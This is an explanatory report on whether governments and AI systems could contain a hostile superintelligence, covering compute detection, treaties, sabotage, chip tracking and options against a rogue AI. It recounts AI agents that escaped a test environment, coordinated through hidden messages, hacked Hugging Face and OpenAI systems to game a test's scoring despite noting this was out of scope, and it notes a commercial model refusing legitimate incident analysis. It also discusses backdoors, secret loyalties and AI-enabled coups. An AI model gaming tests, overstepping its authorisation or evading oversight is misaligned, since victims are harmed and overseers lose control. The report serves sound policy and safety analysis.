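| Protection | Time needed | Ready within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for a well-run online service | Hours or days | Yes |
| Patch on most office computers | Weeks or months | Mostly |
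| Replacement of old hospital and factory equipment | Years | No |
| Vaccine against a new disease | 100 days as a target; 11 months for COVID-19, and longer for poor countries | First doses at best |
| Cleaner air in most public buildings | Years | No |

Even the entry for vaccines is too favourable, because work on a vaccine can't start until someone knows which disease it is for. Defenders learn exactly what to fix when a leading model finds a software flaw, but if a model turns out to be good at designing diseases, they learn only that such diseases are possible. They could use six months to order masks and strengthen checks on DNA orders, but not to develop a vaccine.

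The buffer will also be shorter than the lag between models if the company takes months to recognise what its model can do or to tell the government, and there will be no buffer if a thief copies the weights the day training ends. Governments could start the slow work before there is proof that AI makes it necessary. The money would not be wasted even if the feared attack never came, because cleaner air would prevent some ordinary illness and replacing old hospital computers would stop some ordinary criminals.

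### How much of this would apply to a superintelligence

Physical delays would probably still slow defenders who had a superintelligence. It could shorten a clinical trial by choosing a better vaccine, but people's immune systems would still need time to respond. It could write a software patch in seconds, but a factory owner might not agree to stop production to install it. Attackers face delays too, because a weapon needs materials and equipment, but they can work through those delays in secret.

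In software, a superintelligence might eventually help defenders more than attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the balance to favour defenders decisively if defenders' tools ever find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. A superintelligence seems capable of that, and it could also rewrite old programs from scratch. Their model covers only software flaws, however, so extending the prediction to whole organisations is a guess. An attacker who could no longer find software flaws might still bribe or deceive an employee, which patches can't prevent.

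The transition could be worse for defenders than either the present or the final state. As they go from finding 10% of the flaws to finding all of them, they pass through the middle rows of the table, where progress on both sides gives attackers more ways in. A small organisation could still be at that middle stage when a hostile group first obtained a superintelligence.

Today's evidence supports much weaker predictions for biology. In one trial, nine of 153 novices finished their tasks, but we can infer almost nothing from that about an AI that could guide each movement through a camera or run a laboratory with robots. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could design a disease that gets past every affordable kind of protection.

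## Finding and stopping a hidden project

If a superintelligence could design a disease that gets past every affordable protection, governments would have to stop the people using the superintelligence before they released the disease. Governments would need to notice the project and recognise its purpose while there was still time to intervene.

### Signs of a large project

Electricity use is the hardest thing to hide. Including the earlier allowances for networking and cooling, each installed H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts on average, slightly more than an American home. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which has to leave the building through fans, chillers or water pipes. The last column of the table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster of each size.

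| H100 chips | Average power | Roughly the same use as | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Under 0.13 megawatts | A street of houses | May be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | A hospital | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | A large factory | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 100,000 American homes | Easy |

A site with 100,000 chips needs a substation and high-voltage lines, which show up even in public satellite pictures. The builder could bury the lines, but satellites would probably show the digging. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses as much power as a very large data centre and could conceal one. A cluster of 10,000 chips would still need more cooling equipment than an ordinary warehouse usually has. The power supply and heat of a 1,000-chip cluster would not stand out in an industrial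 district.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. This is probably true of the two largest sizes in the table but not of the smaller ones.

Even a good detection method produces false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that use as much power as 1,000 chips, one of them hides a cluster, and analysts wrongly suspect 1% of the rest. Their list would contain about 100 innocent sites along with the guilty one. Inspectors could visit every site if the government let them in, but bombing them all would be irresponsible because nearly all of them are innocent.

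Other evidence can shorten the list. Chip dealers keep sales records, and a builder has to order electrical transformers and hire technicians who know how to cool a data centre. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing those technicians and having police pose as chip dealers. Smuggled chips are harder to trace through records, but the smugglers may talk to investigators.

All these signs depend on how many chips a project has, not on how it uses them. A regime training a frontier model on 100,000 chips would be easy to spot, but a thief running 62 copies of a stolen superintelligence on 1,000 chips might go unnoticed, even though the thief would be far more dangerous.

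### Sabotage for rivals, chip tracking for everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to stop one another's most dangerous projects by sabotage. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to get a superintelligence for itself alone would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Governments that expect this have little reason to start such a project.

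Sabotage is probably much easier than protecting against it. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so if hackers make chips fail slightly more often, the engineers may put it down to bad luck. A government could bury its data centre to protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the construction.

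Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also warn that a race would be dangerous. A nuclear power that believes a rival's superintelligence would cancel its deterrent may prefer a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. They doubt that a state could keep a project of the necessary size secret. But they conclude that states should agree not to race and verify compliance, because relying on sabotage could start a war.

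Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM loses its deterrent value if rogue regimes or extremists acquire large numbers of chips. To keep chips from those actors, they propose treating AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and would have to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, helped by tamper-evident cameras. Owners would also have to let officials verify that discarded chips no longer worked.

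Chips could report their own location too. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. With several such computers, Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country in most cases. That would not always be enough to tell whether a chip is in North Korea, because the Chinese city of Dandong is just across a river from the North Korean city of Sinuiju. Dandong is in one of the two provinces through which the regime reportedly smuggles its graphics processors.

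A chip that never goes online cannot respond, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips stop working unless they regularly receive new permission. They don't claim that this would be perfectly secure. It would also take years to have much effect, because the world already has chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install the new software.

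### A treaty with numerical limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California want to stop the leading AI projects as well as rogue ones. The institute considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The researchers' draft treaty would have the United States and China halt the development of more capable AI and press all other countries to join.

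| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if inspectors approve the code and data beforehand |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored site |

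These limits are strict. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum computing power, and even DeepSeek V3 took over three times the maximum. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run in the middle band. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them to monitored sites, where existing models could still run.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips to make secret training slow. They calculate that 16 H100s using faster, less precise arithmetic would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4, the same amounts of training would take nearly three weeks and about five years.

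Under the proposed treaty, members would not sell AI chips to countries that stayed outside it. North Korea would find this ban much harder to evade than today's export controls, because China would have promised to stop the smuggling. If a country outside the treaty tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. But the proposal acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

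Scher and colleagues model their treaty partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. That treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb anyway. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside their treaty as dangerous as a thermonuclear war, so by their own standard, their treaty would need a much better record.

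Compliance with the draft's ban on research into better training methods is harder to check than the number of chips in a building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes three kinds of violator. The first is a state with skilled security services, and possibly with secret data centres and a project nobody else knows about. The second is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly expert but usually obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or poorly funded group that continues the research out of conviction, and would probably progress slowly unless it found an entirely new method.

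Inspectors know where to find a company, so they can station auditors there and have an AI check its code for banned research. With a terrorist group or rogue state, someone first has to discover that the project exists. Scher lists 28 possible methods and ranks whistleblowers first for secret projects. He suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family and rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010.

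A large project is much more likely than a small one to be exposed by one of its members. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance per year of informing a foreign government. With 200 members, about the number of authors on DeepSeek's report, the chance that somebody talks within a year is 87%. With 12 members, it is 11%. North Korea could lower each member's chance of talking by threatening their relatives, and a cult could lower it by choosing only its most devoted followers.

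A tip also has to lead to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the host is not allowed to refuse. No member has ever used this right. Scher proposes copying the rule, but a government that was hiding a superintelligence could still refuse entry to inspectors and accept the consequences.

### What force has done to weapons programmes

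States have several times attacked, or considered attacking, a country that seemed to be developing nuclear weapons.

| Case | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| North Korea, 2006 | Nobody attacked; other states tried talks and sanctions | The country tested a bomb and kept building more |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
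| Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet worm broke roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced them, and production recovered |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Heavy damage, but inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium |
| Iran, 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again | Further damage, though bombing cannot show where missing uranium has gone |

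The clearest success was in Syria, where Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor before it started up. The programme depended on that one building and on North Korean help. Even so, the reactor was almost identified too late. US intelligence officials said in 2008 that construction had begun in 2001, but that they had identified the building with confidence only after seeing photographs from inside it in 2007.

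The attack may have made matters worse in Iraq. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011, drawing partly on Iraqi sources, that it made Iraq commit to a programme that had been drifting. Iraq moved the work to hidden sites, and inspectors discovered how large it had become only after the 1991 Gulf War. A regime that lost a data centre could react the same way and spread its remaining chips over sites too small to find.

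For a weak state, though, AI chips would be harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran could make its own centrifuges after Stuxnet, whereas a sanctioned state would have to smuggle in every new chip. A large data centre is also easier to disable than an enrichment plant inside a mountain, because it stops when someone cuts its power or cooling. If a weak state assembled 100,000 chips, a stronger one could probably disable them.

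North Korea is different because it can retaliate. Its artillery near Seoul helped to deter an American attack in 1994, and it now also has nuclear weapons. A government that bombed a North Korean data centre would risk Kim Jong Un seeing this as the start of an attempt to overthrow him. Covert sabotage would be less provocative, but it isn't reliable. Reuters reported in 2015, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had tried to use a worm like Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme, but the attempt failed because the worm could not reach the programme's isolated computers.

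A terrorist group without territory can rarely deter a raid. If its chips are in a rented workshop in Europe, ordinary police can seize them, and if they are in a country with no working government, a small military raid might be enough. Finding the right building is the hard part. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because it suspected the factory of links to nerve gas and al-Qaeda. Its main evidence was a soil sample, and it never published convincing proof that the factory had made weapons.

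Acting too slowly can also lead a group to attack sooner, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Tokyo when it expected a police raid. A group that had already made a pathogen could do the same if it learned that investigators were looking into its electricity use.

### When a few chips are enough

As training methods improve, inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, which governments could probably find, but that they could not find a cluster of 100. The number of chips needed would fall to 100 in 4.2 years if methods become three times as efficient each year, in 2.6 years if they become six times as efficient, and in 1.1 years if they become sixty times as efficient. Distributed training would shorten these times further.

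Much of the progress in methods comes from software experiments that need little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters that small.

He gives two reasons why a research ban might still work. First, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a larger cluster, which inspectors have a better chance of finding. Second, most people obey the law, and most investors avoid illegal projects. He guesses informally that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress at the threefold rate slowed in the same proportion, the 4.2 years would become at least 42.

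That would be a very large gain, but Scher calls his guess speculative, and it assumes that humans do the research. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to monitor. An AI that could do their work would be easy to copy and wouldn't tell outsiders about the project.

Governments would also have to decide when to act. From outside, a cluster training an ordinary chatbot looks much like one training a superintelligence. Even the engineers inside may not know how capable their model will be. Barnett warns that there is no clear "point of no return", and that people may recognise a threshold only after they have crossed it. A government that attacked early might start a war over a harmless commercial service, and its next warning would be less credible.

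Bombing a data centre after training has finished might achieve very little. It would destroy the chips, but a copy of the weights may already be on a portable drive in another city. An enrichment plant is a better target because its owner still needs the machines to make more bomb fuel. If a project is training its own model on 100,000 chips, the best time to act is during construction or the five months or so of training. There is no such period if someone has stolen a finished model.

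In *The Closing Window*, Barnett mainly argues that governments should restrict training because restricting the use of a finished model is much harder. He lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, including the spread of unrecorded chips, companies' political influence, and a war between the United States and China. He considers five almost impossible to reverse. Three of these involve creating or releasing a dangerous model, and the other two are better training methods and new, cheaper approaches to AI.

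Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to consider every cluster that could run it. If all the world's AI chips were in clusters of 100,000, there would be about 200 sites to watch. The same chips would make more than 1.2 million clusters of 16, each large enough to hold a terabyte of weights. Most of the chips will stay in large data centres, but a hostile user needs only one small cluster outside them.

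The draft treaty would not catch that user. It lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, which is enough to run one copy of such a model. The proposal assumes that countries adopt the treaty before a dangerous model exists, and states that controlling the use of one would require much more intrusive measures. Barnett describes two possible measures: checking what people use the model for, or building chips that run only approved models. Either would have to cover very small clusters, and engineers have not yet made such controls secure against a state.

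The argument is weaker if a superintelligence needs a lot of computing power to do anything dangerous. Some current models give better answers when they use more computation on a problem. Barnett notes that if a model became dangerous only with an enormous amount of this computation, it might need a cluster large enough for inspectors to monitor. Nobody yet knows whether this would be true of a superintelligence.

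In the meantime, he recommends measures far less burdensome than a halt. Governments could have small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips, require new chips to verify their location before they work, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. These measures make it harder for an outsider to train a model, but they do less to stop one who already has a model's weights and a few old chips.

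### If a hostile AI has already spread

If an AI had copied itself onto computers around the world, governments could not stop it by raiding one site. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that threatens people on a vast scale. The technical problem would be much the same if a malicious owner had spread the AI on purpose.

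The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires below. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small electronic parts.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion is strong over an area of only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 explosions would be needed to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Larger bombs would not help much, because the pulse stops getting stronger above a certain bomb size. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's strength tenfold, so the data centres running the AI might survive even if the power grid failed. People would then lose the electricity and computers they needed to fight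 the remaining copies of the AI. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. A government could try to corrupt the systems that direct traffic or look up addresses, or cut the cables. A shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. But engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and no government controls all of it. Even a partial shutdown could interrupt hospitals, banks and food deliveries, and scientists would find it harder to share the design of a vaccine.

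Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the hostile one. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would search for its copies and destroy them. If this worked, it could do far less collateral damage than his other options. But these programs are speculative, might fail against a more capable hostile AI, and could themselves escape control.

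Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", but he concludes that none is likely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four early exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

A malicious owner might never let the AI spread. If a group ran the only copy on 16 chips with no outside connection, an internet shutdown would keep the AI from hacking anyone but would not interrupt its work on a pathogen.

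## Whether the leading systems and their governments would act as protectors

Somebody would have to carry out all these measures, and many of them would need powerful AI that does what its owners intend. But in July 2026, some of the most capable AI agents then in existence broke out of the environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked another company. OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack ended.

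### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents that attacked it were copies of two OpenAI models taking a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to cut them off from the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and OpenAI let them investigate on its premises.

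Some of the tasks in the test were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some began assigning work to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, but went ahead.

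The agents ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. None of it could have raised their scores. They had worked out the correct answers within hours of making contact, but wrongly assumed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had reached those answers.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of its own AI monitoring and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish, but the company did not know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI's technical report shows that OpenAI had many chances to notice the problem itself.

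| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission during training | One team saw this and some of the messages |
| 26–27 June | Took over an internal software server | An alert led staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the server with their traffic | Staff found the takeover, replaced the server and restarted the tests |
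| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nothing |
| 16–17 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own systems | Staff read Hugging Face's announcement and asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert started the investigation that linked the agents to Hugging Face |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because its attacker had used them. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, 21 July.

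Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI and had been leaving their messages on its server. This is fairly encouraging for defense but much less so for attribution, because Hugging Face still could not identify the attacker three days after locking it out. The two companies identified it by comparing evidence, which rival governments would be far less likely to do during a crisis.

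The incident is also weak evidence about whether Hugging Face could have held off a more determined attack. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, credited Hugging Face's team with stopping the activity. But Wijk and colleagues found that the activity had already fallen sharply, because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI also had trouble finding every version of the model responsible. It reported shutting the model down by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

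OpenAI limited the investigation by choosing the dates and questions it covered, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators had over a thousand very long records to read in a few days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' work and wrote that they could not rule out deliberate deception. A government would face the same difficulty if only another AI could read a protector AI's records fast enough to check it.

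### Other incidents, and the case that they did little harm

Other AI companies share OpenAI's problem. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

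This continued with newer models. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

An optimist can reply that these systems did limited harm and that people stopped them. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and data it offers the public, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents wanted to cheat on a test, not to hurt anyone, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses in its products would have caught the agents. The company also delayed major training runs afterwards and found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra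 before the public got the model. Barak's argument for containment requires only that the great majority of the defenders' computing power stays on their side, not that the AIs be perfect.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the incidents were near-catastrophes, but it is less convincing as evidence that the same systems would make good protectors. An AI that breaks into a hostile group's computers has to run without the safeguards that stop a commercial model from hacking, and its owners would give it very hard tasks, some of them perhaps impossible. OpenAI's agents went wrong under those conditions. The controls around them failed repeatedly, and the harm stayed small largely because the agents' aim was so narrow.

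A company's caution can also leave everyone without a protector. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and stopped all work with it. That was sensible in July, but if a malicious superintelligence had been loose at the time, the defenders would have had to choose between switching off their strongest system and relying on one they had just caught attacking outsiders.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

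OpenAI's agents misbehaved without anyone intending it, but an enemy could also make a protective system fail deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for someone else. In the simpler form of subversion, a backdoor, the model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation. In the more advanced form, a *secret loyalty*, the model pursues a hidden party's interests wherever it can, without needing a signal.

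Simple backdoors already exist. In 2025 a security researcher working alone got text into the training data of DeepSeek's R1 that later let users bypass the model's safeguards. Advanced backdoors, which would make a model secretly scheme on someone's behalf over long periods, are still hypothetical because current models lack the judgement and persistence. Banerjee and Aarne think models may gain those abilities soon, and they list states, insiders, misaligned AIs and terrorist organisations as possible culprits.

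A secret loyalty would be hard to find because a model's behaviour comes from training and is spread across its weights, so an inspector has no suspicious instruction to look for. Ordinary tests may never include the situation that would reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the computers used for training, checking the data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use. They consider all four badly underdeveloped.

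A group too weak to build its own superintelligence might prefer to corrupt someone else's, though it would need access that few outsiders have. A loyalty planted in one widely used model would affect every chip running it, and in the earlier example the defence could fail if the attacker took over less than 1% of its chips.

### Who can give the orders

Even a perfectly reliable protector would have an owner, and companies own the strongest systems. Their governments can influence these companies but have few clearly established powers to direct them.

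On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the reported commitments requires a company to protect outsiders or to hand its systems to the government in an emergency.

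Five days later, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump had promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, so the force may do more to supervise companies than to defend people.

The US government has stronger powers it could use. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies fill government orders before others when national defence requires it. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to demand reports on the largest training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could probably use the act to claim computing time, but it is much less clear that the act could force a company to remove a model's safeguards and use the model against a foreign target.

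Other governments have even less control. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but not take command of data centres in the United States. China may be better placed to call on its companies because, as Generous and colleagues note, they already work closely with its army, but Chinese systems are somewhat weaker.

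No state is publicly known to run a system that constantly looks for hostile AIs and has authority to act against them. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the US government could make little use of the strongest models for many important defence tasks, because it lacked the computers and bought technology too slowly. They proposed a large research effort to search for new AI-enabled threats, arguing that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover. That research would be useful for early warning but would not be a defence in itself.

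Military development is often discouragingly slow. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade, and the first submarine of the newest American class will take about 11 years to build. Software is quicker to develop, but a state that bought its AI defence through the same process would get a system designed to counter models that attackers had long since replaced.

A private defender can't count on the strongest systems either. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained the attacker's commands. The company instead used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the model that blocked the requests came from a leading US company.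 OpenAI afterwards gave Hugging Face access to models for approved defenders. Such access can solve the problem, but only for organisations that arrange it before an attack.

### What the United States and China have agreed

A government able to stop a hostile project might still decide not to, or another government might obstruct it. The United States and China would matter most, and they share an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported in May that both worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within weeks on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

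Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House named the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. Neither quoted passage mentions the protocol on non-state actors, which would do the most to contain a terrorist group.

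Progress since then has been slow. In November Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings and expected to compare how they test models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November, the next round of talks was still to come, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

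The technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that one trigger for a warning between the US and China would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Even with that requirement, Washington could not have warned anyone about the Hugging Face incident before 20 July, because OpenAI itself did not know about it.

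Earlier talks give little reason to expect much more. At the first official meeting, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, so they can evidently make a narrow promise when neither gives up much.

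### When a rival protects the target

None of these agreements covers what China or Russia would do if the United States found a hidden AI project in North Korea. Their record on North Korea's nuclear weapons is mixed. Both voted for UN sanctions after its nuclear tests, but they vetoed new ones in May 2022. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, at a time when North Korea was supplying ammunition for Russia's war in Ukraine. Either government may tolerate a hidden AI project if it needs something from North Korea.

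China has tolerated a nuclear-armed North Korea partly because it expects Kim never to aim at China. A malicious superintelligence might change that calculation, because it could threaten China as easily as the United States, and China could not be as confident of its safety from an AI that designs diseases. But China would have to believe the American evidence. A warning about a few racks of chips in a warehouse near its border could look like a pretext, especially while the United States was restricting China's own supply of chips.

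A strike could also start a larger war by mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree sharply about which is stronger. A state may enter a crisis unaware that hackers have compromised its systems, and third parties can use AI to deceive both sides. If the United States disabled a Chinese network because a rogue AI was running on it, Chinese commanders might reasonably fear that their missile controls were next. The superpowers spent decades developing procedures for nuclear crises, and Rendall and colleagues see no equivalent yet for very advanced AI.

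A working hotline would help with this, because the attacking government could tell its rival what it was about to do. But if the rival was the target's patron, it could pass on the warning and give the target time to move the chips, so the attacker would have to choose between reassuring its rival and surprising the target.

### The price of watching everyone

Even if governments cooperated, they would still have to find projects as small as 16 chips. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that civilisation could survive some technologies only with extremely effective preventive policing. If a few people would use such a technology whatever the punishment, police would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance. Because people can prepare such attacks at home, police would have to watch almost everybody.

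Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag". Computers would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He does not recommend building it now, and he accepts that even having one ready would create a risk of tyranny.

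The system would also flag many innocent people. Suppose it monitors eight billion people, 100 of whom are planning a catastrophe, and it flags 99 of the plotters but also one in every 100,000 innocent people. About 80,000 innocent people would be on the list, or roughly 800 for every plotter. Police could investigate them all, but only if they had the right to enter a huge number of homes on weak evidence.

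Governments could monitor dangerous materials instead of people. Checks on DNA orders and large chip purchases affect far fewer people and are much easier to justify. They would catch many plots, because most attackers need to buy something unusual, but they would catch fewer if ordinary laboratory equipment were enough. The amount of surveillance needed for containment therefore depends on how hard it remains to turn a superintelligence's advice into a weapon, and nobody yet knows how hard that will be.

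### Protectors who seize power

Whoever ran a system strong enough to contain every hostile AI could also use it against their own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI removes an obstacle to seizing power, because an army of AIs might never refuse orders. People who wanted to overthrow a government have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, Soviet forces did not carry out the plan to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

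The paper describes three main dangers. Leaders could replace people with AIs that are openly loyal to them alone. They could plant secret loyalties to one person in AIs that seem to serve the state. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI abilities to itself, such as planning, hacking and weapons design. Heads of state, military commanders and the heads of AI companies would be best placed to do this.

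Containment could easily increase all three dangers. It gives officials a reason to connect powerful AI to weapons and surveillance, keep its abilities secret, and let it act too quickly for a parliament or court to check. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AIs to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest systems so that no single person controls them. These safeguards would slow a defensive system slightly, which seems acceptable except perhaps against an attack that unfolds in minutes.

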